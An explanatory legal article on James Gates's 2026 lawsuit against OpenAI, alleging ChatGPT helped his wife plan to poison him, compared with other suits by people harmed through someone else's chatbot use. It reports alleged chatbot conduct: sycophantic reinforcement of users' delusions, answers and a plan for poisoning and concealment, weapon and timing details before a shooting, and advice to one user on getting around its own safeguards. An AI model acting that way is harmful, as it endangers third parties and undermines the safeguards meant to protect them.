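# Chatbot harm to people who never used the chatbot: James Gates's lawsuit against OpenAI

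## What James Gates alleges, and the legal terms needed to follow the case

*Gates v. OpenAI* is a civil lawsuit about an alleged poisoning in Charlotte, North Carolina. James Gates filed it on November 5, 2026, in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The defendants are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Gates alleges that during 2025 ChatGPT helped his estranged wife, Cheryl Gates, plan to kill him, and that he became violently ill when she allegedly tried. Police arrested her that October on a charge of attempted murder. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case in April 2026. No court has convicted her, and she faces no pending charges.

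Many suits against chatbot makers concern injuries to the chatbot's user. McGuireWoods's *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) uses the example of *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a Los Angeles suit over the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user. Gates, by contrast, is a non-user, meaning a person hurt through someone else's use of a chatbot. More specifically, he is an alleged target, meaning a person whom a user allegedly planned to harm.

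The public sources on this case carry unequal weight as evidence. A complaint, the document that opens a civil suit, contains one side's untested allegations. An arrest warrant is based on an officer's sworn statement, which a magistrate considers without hearing from the accused. Court filings on the dropped charges record what the prosecutors did. OpenAI has so far given its side only in a statement to the press.

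### The conversations and the illness

According to the complaint, as reported in the Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*, Cheryl Gates, a pediatric occupational therapist, routinely asked ChatGPT about work and household matters before she began asking about her marriage. Scottish Legal News's *And finally… ill-advised* dates her conversations about work and marital problems from early 2025. James Gates alleges in the complaint that she came to treat the chatbot as a confidant and that it "acted as an echo chamber and amplifier" for "delusions" that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and the children with nothing. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds another alleged delusion, that he was abusive.

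These descriptions of his wife's state of mind come from Gates, who is suing for money. No court has ruled on whether she had delusions or whether her fears about him had any basis.

Later, by the same account, she asked ChatGPT about oleander, a poisonous garden shrub. She said she was asking to protect herself, in case her husband fed it to her without her noticing. Screenshots that Gates attached to the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT answering questions about how lethal the plant is and whether someone could hide it. When she asked if an autopsy would reveal it, ChatGPT assured her in its reply that she was asking "for exactly the right reason."

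The allegations leave it unclear whether Gates thinks his wife sincerely feared poisoning at this point. If she did, the chatbot was answering a frightened person and, on his theory, making her fear worse. If the fear was a pretext, she was deceiving the chatbot to get information it might otherwise have withheld. Press accounts of the complaint contain support for both readings, which call for different safeguards.

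Gates alleges that the exchanges then went well beyond general information. *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (KFYI, 2026) reports his claim that ChatGPT gave his wife step-by-step operational details and pointed her to local stores. Law360 quotes the phrase "personalized plan." KFYI reports that the complaint accuses the chatbot of encouraging her, planning the alleged poisoning and having "helped to execute and conceal" it.

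Gates, who works in cybersecurity, says he fell severely ill in July 2025 after drinking sodas and energy drinks at home. The complaint describes cardiac symptoms, stomach pain, weakness and confusion that left him unable to write an intelligible text message. He recovered.

*Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (NTD, 2025) quotes an officer's affidavit, which is a written statement under oath. According to the affidavit, Gates gave police evidence that he had been incapacitated on July 12 and August 18, and that his drink had contained a foreign controlled substance both times. He did not seek medical treatment either time. The officer dated Cheryl Gates's alleged research on ChatGPT from July 8 to September 29. July 8 is also the offense date on the arrest warrant, so in the police account the research and the alleged crime begin on the same day. According to the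 complaint, she was discussing the marriage with ChatGPT months earlier, but the published accounts don't say when she first asked about poison. The order of events will matter because an answer from ChatGPT can have contributed to the July illness only if she received it beforehand.

Gates says he found a handwritten note in September 2025. It listed substances and dosage plans, some labeled "lethal," and had two reminders at the top about his wife's ChatGPT account, one of them to "log out of chat GPT." He took the note to the police. KFYI reports that he became suspicious at the time of the July illness, while the Daily Pioneer reports that he began to suspect his wife only after he found the note.

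### The arrest and the dropped charges

Officers searched the home and the couple's digital records. They reported finding syringes, scales, medications and other equipment in Cheryl Gates's workspace. In the affidavit quoted by NTD, the officer concluded from email, ChatGPT, Meta messages and Apple records that she had researched a plan, made purchases for it and attempted to carry it out.

A magistrate signed the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *Warrant for Arrest* (2025) on October 8, 2025. It contains one count of attempted first-degree murder and one of putting prescription medications into an energy drink to cause "a black out condition or incapacitation." Neither count mentions oleander, the subject of the ChatGPT exchanges that the press has quoted most. A magistrate needs only probable cause to issue a warrant. This means a reasonable ground for believing that the person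 committed the offense, a far lower standard than a conviction requires.

NTD reported that Gates applied for custody of the couple's two children on the same day. Detectives from the department's domestic violence unit arrested Cheryl Gates on October 10. The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs* reported that she also faced charges of stalking and property damage, had been refused bond, and had a public defender. The affidavit described the couple as living separately, so there is some doubt about whose home the July drinks were in.

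Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026. The Daily Pioneer, citing state court filings in Charlotte, reports that the reason was insufficient evidence, and Gates acknowledges the dismissal in his complaint. KFYI reports more specifically that prosecutors could not prove an "overt act," a concrete step toward the crime. The Mecklenburg County District Attorney's Office declined to comment when the civil suit appeared. A dismissal of this kind is neither an acquittal nor a finding against her.

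Cheryl Gates's lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment in November 2026, and the coverage of the suit contains no statement from her. News reports name only OpenAI and Altman as defendants, so she has no formal opportunity to answer her husband's allegations unless one side calls her as a witness or brings her into the case. The closest substitute for her account is what she typed to ChatGPT, including the fear that her husband might poison her, which the public has read in excerpts that his lawyers filed.

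### The lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

The San Francisco case number is CGC-26-641965. Gates seeks an unspecified sum for physical, emotional and financial harm. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. A model is the program that generates the text, and ChatGPT is the service people use to access it. Retiring the model does not end the claim, because Gates wants compensation for a past injury. According to Law360, he also alleges that OpenAI put engagement, meaning how much people use the product, ahead of safety.

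The complaint contains nine claims, a count that both Scottish Legal News and the Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026) give. Press accounts name two of them: negligent design and failure to warn. For the likely shape of the rest, the closest guide is a comparable suit by a user in the same court. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists the following:

- strict product liability for a design defect, and again for failure to warn
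- negligence in design, and again in failing to warn
- negligence based on California's business code
- violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices
- negligent undertaking, which means taking on a protective task and then carrying it out carelessly

Gates's list has two more claims and may differ in other ways. Because he never used the product, he might well need different claims from someone who did.

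In response, an OpenAI spokesperson called safety a top priority and said the company had banned the user and "provided information to law enforcement as part of their investigation into this case." According to KFYI's summary, OpenAI has also expanded crisis resources and strengthened ChatGPT's safety features.

Neither the company's statement nor the news coverage gives a date for the ban. KFYI's paraphrase, that OpenAI banned her while cooperating with the police investigation, suggests that the ban came after Gates had gone to the police, but the spokesperson's own words don't establish that order. The phrase "their investigation" could refer to OpenAI answering a police request or to a police referral, in which a company decides on its own to report a user to law enforcement. The timing matters greatly for Gates because if OpenAI banned the account before or during the summer of 2025,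 a person or automated system at the company had noticed a problem while he was still in danger. If it acted only when detectives got in touch, the ban is no evidence of what the company knew in July.

Coverage up to November 13 mentions no reply from OpenAI in court. In other pending cases, the Daily Pioneer notes, chatbot companies have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech and not subject to product liability law, and have denied direct responsibility for users' crimes. Gates's suit may also be grouped with others in a coordination proceeding, a California procedure that puts related suits before one judge. According to Tech Justice Law, a user's suit against OpenAI joined similar cases in such a proceeding in the San Francisco court in February 2026. None of the reports on Gates's case places it in that group.

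### The legal terms

A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil suit like this one, the plaintiff (the person suing) generally has to show that his account is more likely true than not. The dropped charges therefore do not end Gates's case, but he may have trouble proving it because he will have to prove some of the same events with some of the same evidence.

**Negligence** is liability for failing to take reasonable care when that failure causes injury. A plaintiff must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and actual harm.

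A **duty of care** is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure a given person. The main difficulty here is that OpenAI might owe this duty to Cheryl Gates, its user, but not to her husband. In California, the judge decides whether a duty exists, as a question of law, so James Gates could lose on this point before any jury hears about the note or the drinks.

Courts are more reluctant to find a duty when the injury came through another person's deliberate act. People generally have no duty to protect a stranger from a third party. One exception is a **special relationship**, such as that between therapist and patient, which can require one party to protect others from what someone else does. Much therefore depends on how a court describes the conduct. Gates alleges that ChatGPT actively supplied a plan, which would make this a case about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI can answer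 that the alleged wrong was Cheryl Gates's, and that James Gates's real complaint is that OpenAI failed to stop her.

**Breach** means failing to take the care a reasonable company would have taken, given what OpenAI knew or should have known at the time. Gates would have to identify a specific failure, because a bad outcome alone does not prove breach. The failure might be that GPT-4o kept answering questions about a poisonous plant after the questions turned to autopsies, or that nobody reviewed the conversations.

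**Causation** is the link between the conduct and the injury, and lawyers divide it into two kinds. General causation means that this kind of conduct can cause this kind of harm. Here, that means a chatbot's answers can lead a person to poison someone, or make a poisoning more likely to succeed. Specific causation means that the conduct did cause the harm in this case. Gates has to show that something in a drink made him ill, that his wife put it there, and that ChatGPT's answers were a "substantial factor" (the test California courts use) in her doing so. If he can't prove all three, his claim fails, however bad the chatbot's answers were.

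Under **strict liability**, a plaintiff who proves that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury can hold the maker liable, even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. A **design defect** is a flaw in the product's design, as opposed to a fault in one copy of it. If GPT-4o tended to endorse whatever its users feared, that would be a matter of design, since every user had the same model. Robin Feldman, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal for *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* that a court will weigh the alleged defect against the effect a fix would have on the product. In this case, OpenAI could argue that a chatbot that refused every question about poisonous plants would fail worried parents, gardeners and nurses. Feldman also raised the more basic question of whether AI models are closer to libraries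 or to active advisers. If they are closer to libraries, it is doubtful that product law applies to a chatbot's answers at all.

**Failure to warn** is a claim that the maker did not tell people of a danger it knew or should have known about. It can rest on negligence or strict liability, and it is hard to apply to a non-user. A notice on Cheryl Gates's screen would not have reached her husband, and if she did intend to harm him, it would not have given her any information she needed. James Gates therefore has to argue either that a warning would have changed how she relied on the chatbot's answers, or that OpenAI should have warned him or the police. Warning him or the police would require far more of OpenAI, which would first have to identify him.

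OpenAI may well respond first with a **pleading challenge** (called a demurrer in California), a request to dismiss a suit because its factual allegations, even if true, give the plaintiff no legal claim. The judge doesn't decide at this stage whether the allegations are true. If OpenAI wins, the case can end there, although judges often let a plaintiff rewrite the complaint first. If Gates wins, he still has to prove his allegations, but the case continues and he has a chance to obtain documents and testimony from OpenAI, perhaps including the full chat logs and the date of the ban.

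The gaps in the evidence would hardly matter at that hearing, because the judge would assume that ChatGPT wrote the plan and that Cheryl Gates used it. The account was hers, she was the one who accepted the terms of use, and any warnings appeared on her screen. The judge would then consider what OpenAI owed to the man who fell ill, who had no account in the matter, accepted no terms and saw no warning.

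## Other lawsuits by people hurt through someone else's chatbot use

Gates is not the first non-user to sue OpenAI over a ChatGPT user's actions. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, sued the company in December 2025. A woman using the name Jane Doe sued in April 2026 over a former partner who stalked her. Survivors and relatives of those killed have also sued over mass shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. All of these plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a part in the violence or stalking.

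Suits by users and their families still cover more separate incidents than suits by non-users. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped together twelve suits against OpenAI, nearly all concerning harm to the person using ChatGPT. The comparison changes if individual filings are counted, because a single attack can injure many people. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone had led to 37 claims by September 2026, all on behalf of non-users.

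Gates survived, so his case is at most an alleged attempted homicide, but a widely seen Tom's Guide headline wrongly called it the "10th homicide" that ChatGPT had been accused of abetting in less than two years. The number doesn't match the lawsuits described here either. They cover three incidents, Adams's killing and the two shootings, in which eleven people died, not counting the attackers. Tom's Guide may have included incidents that never led to a suit.

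### Delusions about a particular person

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Adams, and then killed himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The bank alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose," The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. About three weeks after the bank sued, Soelberg's own estate sued the same defendants in federal court. According to the estate's complaint, the chatbot told him that he was not crazy, that people he knew were trying to assassinate him and, eventually, that his mother was trying to kill him.

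One killing therefore led to both a user's suit and a non-user's suit. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because it overlapped with the mother's. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He reasoned that the model might have encouraged delusions and "third-party harm" in a way that caused Adams's death but not Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse, so deciding one case would not necessarily settle the other.

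Seeborg decided only whether two courts could proceed at once, not whether OpenAI owed Adams anything. His reasoning is still relevant to Gates because it suggests that a finding that GPT-4o harmed its users would not by itself prove that it harmed the people around them.

In both the Adams and Gates cases, the user allegedly believed that a close relative was spying on them and feared an attack by that relative, who later came to harm. The reported allegations about the chatbot's role in Soelberg's case concern what he came to believe and don't include advice on how to kill anyone, whereas Gates alleges that ChatGPT both fed his wife's fears and gave her a plan.

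Jane Doe's case is closer to Gates's. She is alive, and the user was a former partner with alleged delusions about her. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, filed *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* in the same San Francisco court on April 9, 2026. According to the complaint, the user, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, became convinced after months of heavy GPT-4o use that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. The chatbot allegedly praised the work as a breakthrough and told him that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he wrote back that ChatGPT now rated him "a level 10 in sanity."

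After Doe ended the relationship, he allegedly had ChatGPT write dozens of reports about her in the style of clinical assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and her 26 percent. Others cited a nonexistent hybrid citation style, supposedly based on that of the American Psychological Association. He sent such reports to her family, friends and managers, so the chatbot's output was part of the harassment as well as an alleged influence on him.

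OpenAI had an early chance to stop him. On August 28, 2025, it deactivated his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal later that day. The next day it told him the deactivation had been a mistake and restored his access. He then sent the company's Trust and Safety team a series of frantic emails, one of which linked to a report with Doe's full name in the title.

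Doe herself wrote to OpenAI on November 13. She named the man, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker," explained what he was doing with ChatGPT and asked the company to ban him. A support agent replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling." She says she heard nothing more. According to her, he used ChatGPT on December 31 to encode a threatening message about her, which he sent to her and her relatives. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial.

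Some of these allegations are better supported than others. Doe did not have the chat logs when she sued, so her lawyers relied on the reports and screenshots he had sent her and the emails he had copied her on. This weakens her most damaging claim, that a human reviewer at OpenAI saw violent material and restored the account anyway. Early in the complaint, her lawyers write that the account under review contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion." But the screenshot with that title dates from about September 25, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the reviewer may never have seen it. Later in the complaint, the lawyers treat the title as a sign that he got worse after the account was restored. Her November warning is much better supported, because she wrote the email and has the reply.

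The suit became urgent because a criminal court had ordered the man's release on April 8, after the state failed to move him to a mental health facility in time. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), Doe's lawyers asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order lasting until the court can hold a fuller hearing. They wanted OpenAI to cut off the man's access and make sure he had not opened new accounts.

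Judge Harold Kahn granted a temporary order on April 13. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he told OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17. The order imposed little burden on OpenAI, since it had already suspended the account. OpenAI said it had done so on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe in November, unless the situation it meant was the man's impending release. The published reports don't give the outcome of the May hearing.

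Kahn's order protected a non-user before any court had decided whether OpenAI owed her a duty of care. It also restricted a user who was not a party to the case and so could not argue for his own right to free speech, as the law professor Eugene Volokh noted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). Cheryl Gates is also not a party to James Gates's lawsuit, which depends on her private conversations.

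### The two mass shootings

Adams and Doe each had a user who was fixated on them, but most of the people suing over the shootings had no such connection to the user.

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, has sued OpenAI in federal court. Madison Askins, a bystander hit by the gunfire, filed her own suit there on July 14, 2026. In August, Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that Reese Gourley, who was also injured, had sued too.

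In *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Askins alleges that ChatGPT talked at length with the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, about suicide, school shootings and notoriety in the days and hours before the attack. It allegedly identified weapons in images he had uploaded, explained how to operate them, told him when the student union was busy and discussed how many victims it would take to attract national attention. She blames GPT-4o's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter users even when that makes its advice worse.

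She also alleges that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. This is a very strong claim, given that he was a student at the university and, by her own account, already had weapons when he asked ChatGPT about them. The weaker claim that the chatbot made the attack easier or more likely would be easier to defend and might be enough.

Nobody is reported to have warned OpenAI about Ikner before the shooting. Askins argues that the company knew in general that ChatGPT could give advice on crimes and violence, and that its systems should have flagged these conversations. OpenAI allegedly had much more specific knowledge about Doe's stalker. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the Florida suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Chabba's widow has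 since replied to a free-speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling has been reported in either dispute. The state of Florida has a separate suit, which a federal judge sent back to state court in September.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI did know about the user's chats about gun violence eight months before the shooting. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police and decided against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post relaying earlier press reports. She opened a second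 account and kept using the chatbot. After the shooting, Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted law enforcement.

Families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims filed the first seven suits in federal court in Northern California. Thirty more followed in September. Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that the new plaintiffs included teachers and students at the school. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits were filed because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued in October. These plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter.

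Their allegations go beyond the failure to call the police. According to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*, a 90-page complaint that became public in December alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent fiction for the shooter. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot had advised her on getting around its safeguards and praised a homemade ammunition device.

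OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that her use fell by over 90 percent after she complained about a newer version and said she would switch to another company's chatbot. The refusals could help OpenAI by suggesting that its safeguards often worked, or help the plaintiffs by suggesting that the company could have noticed a user who set them off so often. Press summaries of the motion don't include the number of refusals before the June ban.

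OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss these suits in September (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The company has also argued *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that another court, here presumably a Canadian one, is better placed to hear. OpenAI filed a further motion to dismiss weeks before December 7, 2026, when a less redacted version became public (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). Some reports mistakenly describe the motion as new that day. In it, OpenAI denies that it had a therapist's duty to warn. The court had not ruled on the motion by December 8.

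### A non-user whose injury was not physical

The oldest of these suits is about a false accusation rather than violence. In May 2023, a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a gun-rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and ChatGPT had invented the accusation. He sued OpenAI for libel, a false written statement that damages someone's reputation.

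*Walters v. OpenAI* survived an early motion to dismiss, but in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three main reasons. A reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT warned about errors and Riehl quickly discovered that the answer was false. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also had no damages to recover, because Riehl never published the claim and Walters conceded that it had done him no actual harm.

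Walters lost for reasons other than being a non-user. Libel law has always protected the person a statement is about, no matter who reads it, so he didn't have to establish a new duty of care, whereas Gates probably will. A Georgia trial court's decision also doesn't bind a California judge.

His suit does show that a chatbot can injure a non-user through words alone, and that such an injury can be hard to prove when the only person who read the words didn't believe them. Doe's evidence on this point is much stronger, because her former partner believed the reports about her and sent them to people she knew and worked with.

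### How Gates's case compares

| Case | Is the injured person alive? | Was the user allegedly delusional? | Did OpenAI have notice about this user before the harm? | Did the chats identify a target? | What did ChatGPT allegedly supply? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Yes | Yes | Unknown; the date of the ban is not public | Yes, her husband | Support for her fears, answers about a poison, a plan | Filed November 5; no reported ruling |
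| Adams | No; her estate is suing | Yes | None reported | Yes, his mother | Support for his delusions | In the coordinated California proceeding |
| Doe | Yes | Yes | Yes: the August 2025 flag, then Doe's own email | Yes, by full name | Support for his delusions, false clinical reports, an encoded threat | No reported outcome of the May hearing |
| Florida State | Askins and Gourley, yes; Chabba, no | Not reported | None reported | A place, but no reported individual | Information about weapons and busy times | No reported ruling on dismissal |
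| Tumbler Ridge | Some plaintiffs survived; others lost relatives | Mental health problems; delusions not reported | Yes: the June 2025 ban | None reported | Violent stories, advice about weapons | Motion to dismiss pending |
| Walters | Yes | No | No | Yes, by name | A false accusation | Lost in May 2025 |

The cases differ most in what OpenAI knew. In Doe's case, OpenAI had flagged the user, and the woman he was targeting had written to the company. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI had concerns about a user, but there is no public sign that it knew whom she would attack. In Gates's case, his wife's conversations allegedly made it obvious whom she had in mind, but nothing made public so far shows that anyone at OpenAI read them before he fell ill in July 2025. If only software could have identified him, his case will test whether that counts as knowledge.

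Gates also has to prove that his wife poisoned him, which OpenAI can dispute. Nobody doubts that Soelberg killed his mother or that Van Rootselaar carried out the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, though OpenAI can still deny responsibility for those attacks.

Gates has one practical advantage, since he already has some of his wife's conversations with ChatGPT. Users can read the chats in their own accounts, and a dead user's family sometimes can too, but a non-user generally has to get them from the attacker or OpenAI. Doe needed a court order to get the logs. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI tried to keep quoted conversations out of the public record, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused on December 3, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications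 Act, a federal law that limits the disclosure of users' electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Other judges don't have to follow her decision, but Gates can cite it if OpenAI relies on that law to withhold the rest of his wife's chats.

### The coordinated California proceeding

Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, puts related suits against OpenAI before one San Francisco judge. Lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs petitioned for it in November 2025 and described the cases as involving "consumers injured or killed" through using ChatGPT, a phrase that does not cover non-users.

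Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026, and the twelve cases listed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) still include *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the suit by Adams's estate. The bank and Matthew Raine, another plaintiff, had opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. Murphy did not record the objectors' reasons. One likely disadvantage for them was delay, because he paused all twelve cases, including challenges to the pleadings, until a new judge could take over. Adams's estate therefore had to wait for any ruling on whether OpenAI owed her a duty.

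Non-users' suits fit with the other coordinated cases on some questions better than on others. According to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, the cases all concern GPT-4o as an allegedly defective product. Evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested that model is as useful to Adams's estate, Doe or Gates as to any user. The injuries are less alike. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the coordinated cases as suits over psychological harm to the plaintiffs or members of their families, which is a poor description of Adams's case, since her son beat her to death. Questions about whether OpenAI owed a duty to outsiders, or what it knew of a threat to a particular person, hardly arise in most of the other eleven cases.

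The Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits cannot join, because they are in federal court and the procedure covers only California's state courts. Doe and Gates both sued in the San Francisco Superior Court over GPT-4o, so either suit could be eligible. There is no public report that the court has added them. If Gates's case joins, he would share the cost of getting documents from OpenAI with many other plaintiffs, but he would probably wait longer for a decision on his own claims.

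The proceeding could affect Gates even if he stays out of it. Murphy assigned any appeals to California's First Appellate District, and a published decision from a California appeals court binds trial courts throughout the state. If the coordination judge rules on what OpenAI owed Adams and the losing side appeals, a published ruling on that appeal could settle much of Gates's case before a San Francisco judge considers it.

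## The view that OpenAI owed Gates no duty

OpenAI has not yet answered Gates in court, but its filings in other cases suggest how it could argue that it owed him no duty. On this view, if someone poisoned James Gates, that person is responsible, and OpenAI is no more liable than the publisher of a gardening book. Older court decisions in favor of publishers, phone makers and websites support this view, and in several of them the injured person had not been using the product.

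OpenAI's possible arguments affect different claims. If a judge finds that OpenAI owed Gates no duty of care, his negligence claims fail, but any strict liability claims could continue. Those would fail if the judge finds that ChatGPT is not a product, though the negligence claims would survive. A defense based on free speech or the federal law known as Section 230 could defeat both kinds of claim.

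### Controlling what another person does

The California Supreme Court applied the general rule against a duty to protect strangers in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a suit by young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them. The court held that an organization that did not create a danger has to protect people from it only if an exception applies, such as a special relationship. Being able to foresee the crime is not enough to create a duty. The athletes therefore lost their claim against the US Olympic Committee.

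OpenAI has taken a similar position on the mass shootings. Law360 reports that in the Florida State case, the company denied any duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, much as it denied having a therapist's duty in the Tumbler Ridge cases. IT之家 points out that in making the Tumbler Ridge defense, OpenAI did not deny that ChatGPT wrote the disputed passages.

*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) may be the California decision that helps OpenAI most. On Christmas Eve 2014, a driver in Texas who was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service, crashed into the Modisette family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter, Moriah. The family, who had no connection to the driver's phone, argued that Apple should have locked FaceTime while people were driving, and that it knew how to because it had applied for a patent on such a lock in 2008. A trial judge dismissed the suit on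 a pleading challenge, and a California appeals court upheld the dismissal.

The appeals court started from California's default rule that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others. It then asked whether public policy justified an exception for phone makers. California judges decide this by weighing several factors, including how foreseeable the injury was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and what burden a duty would impose. The court found the connection between Apple's design and the crash too remote, even if such accidents were foreseeable. A duty would also have burdened phone makers and the public, who use phones in cars for many harmless purposes. Separately, the court held that Apple's design was not a legal cause of the injuries.

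OpenAI can argue that Gates's case is weaker than the Modisettes'. The driver in their case was careless, whereas Cheryl Gates allegedly acted on purpose and in secret, which puts her conduct further outside a company's control. Refusing dangerous requests also has drawbacks, because a chatbot can't easily tell a poisoner from a frightened spouse, just as a phone in a moving car can't easily tell a driver from a passenger.

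The US Supreme Court gave technology companies further support in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding the group by letting it use their services. All nine justices ruled for the companies, comparing social media to phone and email services. They saw no general duty for such services to cut off customers after learning that those customers were using them for crime. The case concerned a federal terrorism statute, so it doesn't control a California negligence claim, but it shows that the justices are wary of blaming a widely available service for what a few of its users do.

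Gates, however, alleges more than a failure to intervene. He alleges that ChatGPT wrote Cheryl Gates a plan. By contrast, FaceTime only carried the driver's call, and the Islamic State wrote its own posts.

A 1975 California case, *Weirum v. RKO General*, fits that allegation better. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to listeners who could find a disc jockey as he drove around the area. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another motorist, Ronald Weirum, off the road and killed him. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners, but the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Weirum's family because the station's own broadcasts had created the danger. Weirum was a bystander to the contest, much as Gates was to his wife's conversations.

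*Weirum* has limits as a precedent because the court emphasized how unusual it was for the station to urge people, live on air, to hurry. Gates would have to show that ChatGPT did something comparable. Step-by-step help with a poisoning might qualify, but an answer about how poisonous a shrub is probably wouldn't.

OpenAI also argues that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between the company and the injury. Sometimes it does, but the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, makes an exception where the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the key to someone's house can't escape liability by pointing out that burglary is a crime. A chatbot should refuse to help plan a poisoning mainly because the user might carry it out, so Cheryl Gates's alleged intent would not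 automatically protect OpenAI.

OpenAI could also dispute causation, as it did when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user, sued over his suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, pointing to risk factors that predated his use of the chatbot and to more than 100 messages directing him to seek help. Against Gates, OpenAI could argue that the marriage was failing and that his wife would have acted anyway. But this argument depends on evidence, so it is a poor basis for challenging the complaint itself.

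The no-duty argument is therefore strong against any claim that OpenAI should have noticed Cheryl Gates, banned her or called the police, unless a special relationship exists. It is much weaker against a claim about what ChatGPT wrote to her.

### Whether an answer is a product

The argument that information is not a product usually starts with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms became critically ill after eating them and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against them under California law. The court reasoned that product liability was made for physical objects, and that applying it to the ideas in a book would discourage people from publishing. Their negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has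 no duty to check that a book is accurate.

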